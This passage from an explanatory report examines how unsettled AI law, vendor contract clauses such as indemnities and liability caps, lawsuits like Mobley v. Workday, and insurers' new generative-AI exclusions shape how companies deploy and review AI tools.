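A company also has to guess whether state laws like Colorado's will survive. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed each federal attempt to override them since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override state law, and in June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House circulated a draft that would do so for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose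 AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described the draft as covering state AI laws, while GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described it as covering state laws on AI development. The difference matters to deployers because an override limited to development could leave in place rules about how an employer uses a hiring tool.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) expected the mixture of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard had become possible. That possibility gives a company another reason to wait before building a compliance program for one state.

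Federal policy on the AI models themselves has been even harder to predict. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An October 2026 article in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary in name only. It also says the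 administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it.

These rules don't make anyone pay for harm, so Craswell and Calfee's model barely applies to them. They affect deployers by making it more valuable to wait. A company that had built its customer service around one of Anthropic's withdrawn models would have had to switch or stop for nearly three weeks. A company could protect itself by keeping a second supplier, as Samsung does, or by delaying the project. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the administration's approach as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. By the end of June, some in the technology industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which cited Politico. Baker and Raskolnikov's argument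 predicts this reaction from firms that disliked the earlier rules but could plan around them.

### What companies did

The most visible reaction to unclear rules has been developers keeping products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it wouldn't bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to EU customers that year, blaming uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text, citing unpredictable European regulation. Meta's dispute was largely with privacy regulators over using Europeans' posts as training data.

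Neither Apple nor Meta cited the risk of paying for harm that its AI might cause. Both were also arguing with European regulators at the time, and withholding products helped their case. Apple's features reached EU iPhones the following spring. Still, European deployers that wanted to build on Meta's new models faced something like a ban, however careful they would have been.

There is less evidence of delays by deployers themselves. The abandoned projects that Chappidi and Singh studied don't isolate the effect of unclear law, because some of the systems dropped over legal concerns probably conflicted with clear rules. The people who told Yu and Talwalkar that they didn't know who would be liable offer more direct evidence, but they were talking about their own use of tools, not their organizations' plans.

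Uber reacted in the opposite way. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. It argued that the rule didn't apply because a person behind the wheel had to monitor the car. The state revoked the cars' registrations a week later, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which didn't require such a permit. In March 2018 one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators mainly blamed the inattentive operator but also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and supervised its operators badly.

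Uber interpreted an ambiguous rule in its own favor, then chose a state that had no such rule. It was still subject to the law there, and it settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

### Does ordinary law already cover AI?

When companies complain that AI law is unclear, a common reply is that ordinary law already covers the harm, and Uber's settlement supports that reply. The European Parliament's internal market committee considered the AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* reports that Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said withdrawing it wouldn't change much. Moffatt beat Air Canada with an ordinary negligence claim, and the UK taskforce answered most of its questions about AI using existing English law.

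A company that skips its checks because no AI statute applies to it is mistaken, since it can be liable without one. It thinks it faces lenient courts when it may face severe ones. Telling it so is easy and might change its behavior, provided that injured people can prove their claims.

The reply is less help to an overcautious company, because knowing that the law requires reasonable care doesn't tell it how much review is enough. A few legislatures have tried to be more specific, as Texas has with a statutory defense, but most companies have only the general standard. In the mock-jury experiments on the brain-bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient could more than double, depending on what the AI had reported and whether they knew its error rate. Much of the uncertainty has nothing to do with AI, since the radiologist's odds were close to 50-50 in the version without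 it.

Unclear law is a poor explanation for the company-wide bans of 2023. Cisco's September 2025 survey found few such bans left. In the preceding months, the Commission had abandoned the liability directive and Colorado had postponed its act, so companies were lifting bans while the law was not getting clearer. But Cisco asked about generative AI in general, while the AI Act's high-risk duties and Colorado's act mainly concern tools that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. A company could easily have let its staff use a chatbot and still be waiting to buy a hiring tool.

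## How contracts between AI vendors and customers move the risk

A company that can't predict what a court will expect of it can still use its contract with the developer (usually called the vendor) to settle in advance who pays if it loses in court. The terms can determine whether the company bans a tool and how carefully it uses one.

### Four clauses and one claim

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from specified claims, usually including lawyers' fees. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other, often to the fees paid in a year. A disclaimer is a statement that the developer does not promise the output is correct. Usage rules forbid some uses or require safeguards, and a customer that breaks them can lose its other protections.

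Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* quotes a disclaimer from three software agreements, in which customers acknowledge that they shouldn't rely on factual statements in the AI's output without checking them independently. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* requires companies that build products on OpenAI's models through Microsoft to test thoroughly and have meaningful human oversight, as appropriate for the application.

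In an invented example, a hardware chain pays $24,000 a year for a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot overstates how much weight a wall bracket can hold, a shelf falls on a shopper, and a court finds that the chain should have checked the advice. The chain owes the shopper $300,000 and its lawyers $50,000.

The customer never signed the chain's contract with the developer, so the chain owes the customer the full $300,000 whatever the terms of that contract. The chain then tries to recover some of its $350,000 loss from the developer. If the contract has an indemnity, it probably covers only claims that the tool infringed someone's intellectual property. The chain could sue for breach of contract, but the developer never promised accurate answers and had told the chain to check them. If the chain had negotiated a promise of accuracy, it could show a breach, but the liability cap would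 limit its recovery to $24,000, about 7% of its loss.

| Claim that costs the chain $350,000 | Contract with the developer | Chain recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice injures a customer | Standard disclaimer | $0 |
| Bad advice injures a customer | Promise of accuracy, capped at one year's fees | $24,000 |
| Bad advice injures a customer | Indemnity for harmful output, capped at ten times the yearly fee | $240,000 |
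| Chatbot copies a protected manual | Uncapped copyright indemnity, safety filters on | $350,000 |
| Chatbot copies a protected manual | Uncapped copyright indemnity, safety filters off | $0 |

If the contract also required an employee to review safety advice and nobody did, the developer could refuse even the negotiated payments. The injured customer might also sue the developer, and the chain might then have to cover the developer's losses. Anthropic's commercial terms similarly require its customers to cover third-party claims that arise from the customers' own data or from violations of Anthropic's policies, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* warns lawyers who buy AI tools that some suppliers are unlikely to grant indemnities and may ask the customer to indemnify them for whatever it types in.

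Large customers do push back, and Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, a law firm's advice to startups that sell AI, reports that corporate buyers now commonly ask developers to cover claims over output. It advises startups to treat infringement claims separately from claims over harmful content, tie any indemnity to the fees paid, and exclude claims caused by the customer's misuse. An indemnity protects the customer only as far as the developer can pay, and the developer's insurance may exclude claims about AI.

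### What the standard terms offer

The most-cited figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are. Olga Mack published them through CodeX, Stanford's center for legal technology. Her *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI contracts with subscription software contracts in general.

| Term | AI contracts | Subscription software |
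|---|---|---|
| Developer caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Developer covers third-party intellectual property claims | 33% | not given |
| Developer promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Developer promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

About 62% of the AI contracts leave the customer's liability unlimited, while only 12% leave the developer's unlimited. Caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts, so the bigger difference is in what AI developers promise. If a contract contains no promise about accuracy or legal compliance, the customer has little to sue over, so the size of the cap hardly matters.

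Mack describes the sample as contracts from various AI vendors, drawn from a platform that holds thousands of IT agreements, but doesn't give the number of AI contracts or the dates when TermScout collected them. The percentages are also shares of contracts, not of customers. The largest developers offer businesses the intellectual property indemnity, so the share of business customers who have one may be well above 33%.

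### The copyright promises

Microsoft (2023) announced the best-known indemnity on 7 September. It promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright suits over the output and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customer had used the product's built-in guardrails and content filters.

Microsoft later extended the promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, where customers can change the safety settings. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes protection for these customers depend on whether they have put in place every safeguard the documentation requires. Users of Copilots with fixed safety systems don't have this extra duty. Customers also must not try to generate infringing material or enter content they have no right to use. Directions on Microsoft (2023) reported one expert's worry that these conditions might act as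 a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. The promise also wouldn't cover a company whose AI-made logo happens to resemble an existing trademark, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all made similar promises by the end of 2023. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that each has its own exceptions and that users of free versions generally get no protection. Anthropic's clause, which ConductAtlas quotes, covers claims that a customer's paid use infringes someone's intellectual property, whether through the output or Anthropic's training data. It excludes some claims arising from the customer's own prompts, forbidden uses or willful misconduct.

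These promises cover intellectual property claims, so they don't require the vendor to pay when an answer is wrong. If Air Canada's chatbot had run on one of these companies' models, the airline itself would still have had to pay Moffatt the fare difference.

It makes some sense for the developer to bear the risk of copying and the customer to bear the risk of wrong answers. A customer can't inspect the training data, and the developer can reduce copying for all its customers at once by improving a filter. The damage from wrong answers depends much more on what the customer does with them, but it also depends on how often the system is wrong, which is up to the developer. A developer that never pays for wrong answers has less reason to prevent them.

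### Hospital contracts

Wrong answers pose a much greater risk to hospitals than copied text, so hospitals negotiate over liability for the output itself. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* reports that developers typically try to exclude responsibility for output, especially if the hospital has customized the model, and to limit indemnities to intended uses. Hospitals may win a "supercap", a higher liability limit for claims such as patient harm, and some developers now offer limited coverage for claims over output.

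One sample clause keeps the hospital responsible for clinical decisions and makes the developer liable for output that misses agreed accuracy standards or contains material errors "directly attributable" to its platform. A tool can meet a 95% accuracy target and still be wrong for one patient in 20, so a hospital sued over one patient's care would rely mostly on the material-errors provision. The two sides could then argue at length over whose error it was.

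Morgan Lewis, another law firm, advised hospitals in June 2026 to divide responsibility by cause, separating flaws in the model's design from causes such as the hospital's own bad data. It also recommended that the hospital keep the final clinical decision and document each time staff override the tool. These records would help a hospital learn which alerts its doctors ignore. But they would also prove to a jury that a radiologist had dismissed a correct alarm, which was the worst position for radiologists in the mock-jury experiments.

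### How one clause can end a ban and invite carelessness

In the example of the 1,000 customer requests, a deployer that expected to pay double the AI's harm banned the tool. Suppose the developer now agrees to cover a share of what the deployer has to pay. The table shows the deployer's gain from each choice, in thousands of dollars.

| Developer covers | Ban | Unreviewed use | Reviewed use |
|---|---|---|---|
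| Nothing | 0 | −40 | −8 |
| 50% | 0 | −10 | 2 |
| 90% | 0 | 14 | 10 |
| 90%, but only if staff reviewed the output | 0 | −40 | 10 |

If the vendor indemnifies the deployer for less than 40% of its costs, the deployer keeps its ban on the tool. Between 40% and 80%, the deployer uses the tool with review. Above 80%, it uses the tool without review, because review costs it 8 and saves it less than that.

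The table leaves out what the developer would charge for the indemnity. With 50% cover and review, the developer expects to pay 10. If it adds 10 to its price, the deployer is back at −8 and bans the tool again. An indemnity ends a ban only if the developer can handle claims more cheaply than the deployer, perhaps because it defends the same kind of suit for many customers, or if the deployer had overestimated the danger. Copyright may be such a case, since a developer knows much more than its customers about what its model was trained on.

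Making the indemnity depend on review solves the problem in the last row, provided the developer can tell whether anyone reviewed the output. The developer can easily check whether a content filter was on, but it is much harder to find out whether an employee read an answer carefully or just clicked "approve."

### Who should pay, the developer or the deployer?

Legislators face the same choice when they decide whom an injured person can sue. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this choice mathematically. Unlike the cancer-drug dosage model, which Singh also co-wrote, it covers how liability affects the AI's accuracy as well as how people use it.

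A deployer, such as an engineering firm, chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one, such as a new bridge design, that earns V. With probability q the risky option goes wrong, strangers suffer harm H, and the deployer loses d in reputation. An AI system recommends one of the two options. With probability p the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, basing its answer on false information, and is right only half the time. Before acting on a recommendation to take the risky option, the deployer can pay k for a check that exposes a hallucination with probability m.

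One of their illustrations sets V at 4, H at 20, d at 4, q at 30%, k at 0.2 and m at 80%. Without the AI's advice, the risky course is worth 4 − 30% × 24 = −3.2, so a deployer that had to pay for the harm would avoid it. By their formulas, that deployer ignores the AI if p is below 14%, uses it with checks if p is between 14% and 89%, and follows it unchecked above 89%. Because the deployer bears all the costs of its decision, these choices are also best for everyone, for a system of given accuracy.

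If the developer pays for harm that follows from its system's advice, the deployer risks only its reputation. The risky course is then worth 4 − 30% × 4 = 2.8 to the deployer, even if the deployer knows nothing about the danger, so it acts on every go-ahead from the system without checking.

Developer liability does give developers a reason to improve accuracy, though. In the model, customers can't observe how much a developer has spent on accuracy, so the developer can't charge more for a better system. It therefore spends nothing on improvement unless it has to pay for harm, in which case it improves the system until the next improvement would cost more than the damages it avoids.

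Which rule is better depends on how accurate the system would be from progress in the field alone, without any effort by this developer. With the cost of improvement assumed in the illustration, deployer liability gives the better total result when this starting accuracy is between 14% and about 65%, because the deployer's checks are worth more than the extra accuracy that developer liability would bring. Above 65%, developer liability is better, so a law that suits an unreliable technology may no longer suit it once it improves. For activities safe enough that a deployer would go ahead without any advice, developer liability is always better in the model, because who pays makes no difference to checking.

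The deployer's concern for its reputation can partly substitute for liability. If d were 20 instead of 4, the deployer would check at reliabilities between 10% and 83% even though the developer paid for the harm. If the deployer had to pay for the harm itself, it would check between 25% and 96%. When the developer pays, the deployer therefore still uses some systems that are too poor and trusts some others too early, but it no longer follows every recommendation without checking.

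De Chiara and colleagues also conclude that concern for reputation can make developer liability reduce adoption. When the developer is liable, a deployer that knows it won't bother to check the AI's output might refuse the system for fear of embarrassment, although it would use and check the same system if it were liable itself. This contradicts their own formulas, in which shifting liability to the developer never leaves the deployer worse off, whether or not it uses the AI and checks it. The shift therefore can't make a system of the same accuracy and price less attractive. The condition they derive for the refusal is impossible to meet, because it requires a check to expose more than 100% of hallucinations.

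Adoption can also fall in the model because a liable developer that expects its customers to be reckless may set a price that nobody will pay. In the illustration, this happens when the system's starting reliability is between 14% and about 23%. If the deployer were liable instead, it would buy such a system and check it.

### Paying only if the deployer checked

Their third rule makes the developer pay only if the deployer checked the recommendation, much like the conditional indemnity in the table. This keeps the deployer checking, but too much, because each check also protects it from liability. In the illustration, the deployer keeps checking until reliability reaches 93%, even though checks stop being worth their cost at 89%. Doctors do something similar when they order a needless scan to have evidence for a court.

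The rule works less well if the deployer can prove that it checked but nobody can prove what the check found. A deployer with little reputation at stake then checks only to pass on the liability, and goes ahead even when the check finds a hallucination. Once a system is reliable enough that the deployer stops checking, the developer never pays and has no reason to improve it further.

Careful customers also weaken the developer's incentive to reduce hallucinations. If a customer catches 80% of them, the developer avoids 80% of the damages and so gains less from each improvement.

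De Chiara and colleagues apply their model to Microsoft's copyright promise. They argue that the promise can encourage customers to adopt the product and commit Microsoft to work harder at avoiding infringement, since Microsoft pays when it fails. By the same logic, a developer that promised to pay for some of the harm from wrong answers would give customers a reason to believe its answers are accurate.

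In the model, the conflict between checking and accuracy exists only because customers can't see how accurate a system is. If they could, deployer liability alone would produce the best result, because developers could charge more for better systems. Independent tests and enforceable promises of accuracy could therefore replace some developer liability, though judging by Mack's figures, few contracts contain such promises. The model also assumes that there is only one developer and that whoever is liable can pay in full, which a small startup often couldn't.

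### Suing the vendor directly

Caps and disclaimers protect a developer only from its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold a software company directly responsible under US discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), all of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

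The federal laws he relied on apply to employers and to any "agent" of an employer. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent, because employers had plausibly handed it part of the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage, regardless of intent.

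In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case preliminarily allowed a nationwide group action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she let most of the newer claims proceed, including one that the software screens out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies the claims and says its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

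On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class actions that the plaintiffs want, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

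Workday also argues that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from unintended disadvantage, as two federal appeals courts have held, HR Dive reports. It adds that a 2017 decision to the contrary relied on the practice of courts deferring to federal agencies, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Chang thinks Lin's agency theory would survive that change, because it rests on the wording of the statutes and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

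A victory for Mobley would give developers a reason to test their hiring tools for bias, whatever their contracts with employers said. Employers would remain liable for their own decisions, so applicants could sue both. Developers would probably try to pass the cost back to employers by raising prices or asking for indemnity.

Vendors could also try to avoid taking part in hiring decisions. Lin's reasoning depends on the software taking part in choosing candidates, and Chang would exempt a company that merely supplies a database. Workday already argues that its customers configure the features and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. A usage rule requiring a human to make every rejection would strengthen that defense, even if an employer's recruiters accept whatever ranking the software gives them.

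## How insurers' exclusions and conditions change AI use

A deployer that can't recover its losses from the developer may recover them from an insurer. Most businesses carry liability insurance, which pays the damages they owe to other people and usually the cost of fighting the claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that insurers pay about 90% of the money that accident victims and other successful claimants receive. Many companies therefore feel the threat of damages mainly through what their insurer charges, requires or refuses to cover.

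### How insurance weakens care and can restore it

A $350,000 loss like the hardware chain's could ruin a small business, but an insurer that collects premiums from thousands of businesses can easily pay it. Insurance should therefore make nervous companies less likely to ban useful tools. It also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

In the example of the 1,000 customer requests, a deployer that pays for all of the AI's harm has staff review the output. The table shows the deployer's gain, in thousands of dollars, under various insurance terms.

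| Insurance | Unreviewed use | Reviewed use |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 2 |
| Full cover at a price of 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Full cover at a price of 30 | −10 | −18 |
| Full cover at 10 with review, 30 without | −10 | 2 |
| Cover for half of each loss at a price of 5 | 0 | 2 |

An insurer that assumes its customers review the output charges 10, the harm it expects from reviewed use. A customer then saves 8 by skipping the review, and the insurer pays out 30. If the insurer raises its price to 30, nobody wants the policy. To stay in business, it must either find out who reviews and price accordingly, or leave customers with enough of each loss that they choose to review. A customer reviews if it keeps more than 40% of the loss, the same threshold as for a deployer that escapes part of its liability.

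Trout lists several ways insurers can influence customers' behavior: deductibles (the part of a claim that the customer pays), premiums based on each customer's risk, inspections, safety conditions, and refusals to insure or to pay. In one US study he cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer.

Insurance that requires review can end a ban. Suppose a deployer has banned the tool because it fears one ruinous claim and counts the AI's harm at twice its actual size. If an insurer offers full cover for a premium of 11 and requires review, the deployer gains 1 by lifting the ban and uses the tool carefully.

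### From silence to exclusion

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses involving AI like any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. Insurers also worry that one badly adjusted AI system could produce thousands of identical claims at once.

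The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most US insurers use for commercial general liability, the basic policy against claims for injury and property damage. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional forms that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. An insurer can attach one to a policy, write its own exclusion or do neither. The three forms would have different effects on the hardware chain whose chatbot gave bad advice about a wall bracket.

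| Form | What it removes | The shopper hurt by the falling shelf |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) | Not covered |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Still covered |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work | Probably not covered, if the chain relies on such a policy |

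The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition clearly covers a chatbot, but insurers and customers could disagree about whether it covers a camera system that only passes or rejects parts on a production line.

Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for just one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could have a later claim excluded if that estimate contributed to it.

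The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone might trigger it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies to a company's AI policies and procedures, and to its failure to spot AI-made content from someone else. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes similar wording from other insurers but says customers can often negotiate such terms.

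### How many companies have lost cover

By July 31, 2026, insurers had filed 4,078 generative AI exclusions with state regulators, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force, according to figures Rosanes takes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Filings are counted state by state, so one insurer can account for many. A filing gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion and doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. The title of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) doesn't make this distinction, though he published *Most carriers are silent on AI* (2026) two days later.

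*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives similar evidence. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. But AIG, one of the largest insurers, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

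Insurers have a commercial reason to limit AI exclusions, since a policy that excludes something every customer does is harder to sell. Customers may also lose only part of their protection. According to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a basic policy reaches its limit. A company with an exclusion only in those policies would still be covered for a modest claim. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for AI losses, though they are a poor fit for harm caused by wrong answers.

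### Stop, buy or carry on

When an insurance policy excludes harm caused by AI, the company using the AI bears the whole loss, however careful it was. This removes the moral hazard of insurance, which is that a company takes less care when its insurer will pay. A company that can afford the loss and judges the risk calmly therefore reviews the AI's output. A frightened company stops using the tool, and one that expects to pay for little of the harm keeps using it without review.

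CSIS expects many companies to stop using AI where they can't insure it. It argues that an activity a business can't insure is, for many, "effectively prohibited". Customers often refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they have insurance. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that construction contracts usually require general liability cover and don't mention AI, so a contractor whose policy has the new exclusion could break its contract without knowing. But CSIS's claim is a forecast, and it doesn't count projects that companies have stopped for lack of cover. Contractors' use of AI seems to be growing. In a survey by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% of contractors reported that AI had a measurable effect on their business in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier.

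There is more evidence that companies want specialist cover than that they buy it. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Their answers did not commit them to buying it, though, and Fenwick reports that companies have not yet widely adopted these products.

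The most common response to these exclusions is probably to keep using AI uninsured, and many companies haven't chosen to do so. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that "most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies" and that many have lost cover without realizing it. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in the problem, but no survey in these reports contradicts her. A company that wrongly believes it is insured is the worst case for safety, because it takes as little care as an insured company but no insurer checks what it does.

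Banning AI doesn't necessarily protect a company from gaps in its insurance cover. Jeziorski (2026), an insurance broker, warns in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that when employees paste confidential data into public AI tools, insurers may treat it as a failure to maintain promised security controls and refuse to pay. Jeziorski advises companies to set rules for AI use, decide where a person must review the output, and ask insurers for explicit AI cover.

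### When the vendor has no cover either

A deployer without insurance depends more on its vendor's promise to cover losses. Large developers can pay many claims from their own funds, but startups often can't. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* points out that technology vendors' insurance policies often exclude losses from false AI output.

Suppose the hardware chain has negotiated an indemnity of up to $240,000 from a startup with few assets and a $2 million insurance policy. If no other customer has a claim, the chain gets its $240,000. If the same chatbot error injures shoppers at 100 chains, the startup owes $24 million and each chain gets about $20,000. If the startup's policy excludes AI, they get almost nothing.

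Customers sometimes ask a vendor to name them on its policy as an "additional insured". Honigman warns that this is false comfort, because the customer gets no more protection than the policy gives the vendor. It advises customers to check the exclusions as well as the certificate of insurance. AI developers' own insurance is also limited. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, a month after Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

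### When insurers make their customers safer

Trout examines when insurers' efforts to make companies careful outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes. He works for an AI insurance seller, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), though it didn't fund the research. He argues that insurers can improve safety only where companies would otherwise take too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay for a disaster, their managers are overconfident, or competitors push them to cut corners.

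Whether insurers improve their customers' safety depends partly on the size of the policy. Checking on a customer costs money, so insurers concentrate on large companies, and insurance professionals told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention. Similarly, studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduced catastrophic accidents, such as major leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. Specialist insurers, and mutuals owned by their policyholders, tend to improve safety more than general insurers do.

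This is discouraging for most deployers. Insurers make the least effort when the policy is small and the errors are many but minor, as with a shop's chatbot. The chatbot's errors mostly harm customers, who can take their business elsewhere, so Trout expects insurance to add less there than it would where strangers are harmed.

An insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing harm or by making claims harder to win, and the law affects which it does. Trout cites research showing that insurers coached employers more on avoiding discrimination suits than on running a fair workplace. Where courts judge care by an industry's usual practice, an insurer gains by bringing its worst customers up to that standard but may lose by raising it for everyone. A deployer's insurer might likewise want proof that someone approved each AI answer, whether or not the review caught any errors. Trout therefore thinks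 insurance works better when liability is clear and strict, and when the law is stable enough for insurers to set prices.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers' conditions may not make AI use much safer. In a study summarized by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, but kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently.

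### Policies that require tests

AIUC insures AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and ties coverage to testing. Its certificate, AIUC-1, requires a system to undergo more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other adversarial tests. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by the certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer and told Reinsurance News that safer systems get better terms.

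AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, although outside auditors collect the evidence. A company that sells certificates has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms they rated paid their fees. Unlike those agencies, AIUC loses money if a system it certified causes harm, which gives it an incentive to be strict. But that incentive may be weak at first, because AIUC collects premiums now and lawsuits take years.

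Under Munich Re's aiSure, the insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. This gives both sides a reason to measure performance. This kind of policy suits a tool whose answers someone can score, such as one that screens mortgage applications, better than a general-purpose chatbot.

Testudo's policy is the closest to what an ordinary deployer needs. It covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, for instance in customer service, and pays for injuries, financial losses and copyright claims arising from the output. Big I reports that it involves no "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes it easier to buy, but an insurer that doesn't check whether customers review the output can't charge less to those who do. One test of a developer's product can serve thousands of customers, but someone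 would have to check each deployer's review separately. Certification may therefore improve AI products without making companies use them much more carefully.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. The main economic argument for requiring it is that judgment-proof companies, which are unable to pay the full damages a court could award, have little reason to buy insurance against losses they would never pay.

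In the example, a deployer that pays for only 5% of the harm skips the review. If the law made it buy full cover, and the insurer charged 10 with review and 30 without, it would review the output and gain 2. But if the insurer couldn't tell who reviewed, it would have to charge everyone 30, and the deployer would give up the tool. Compulsory insurance would then have eliminated the total value of 40 that the tool produced even without review.

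Insurers normally base prices on past claims, but they have few for AI. CSIS notes that false or unauthorized content from AI systems has led to losses ranging from C$812 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic, so any average would be a guess. Trout replies that insurers have learned to price some rare disasters, such as terrorism after 2001, by modeling how they happen. Insurers do much worse with dangers nobody has anticipated, such as the long pandemic lockdowns, but he doubts that governments or markets do any better at foreseeing them.

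Judging by Trout's figures, the lack of data seems to make cover expensive and very large cover unavailable. Insurers he spoke to might charge 6 to 10% of the maximum payout each year for catastrophic AI risks, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects them to refuse cover far above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to push the leading developers to form their own mutual insurer, with cover of about $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes. He opposes a broad insurance requirement that includes deployers, because he thinks it would produce many small policies that insurers barely scrutinize.

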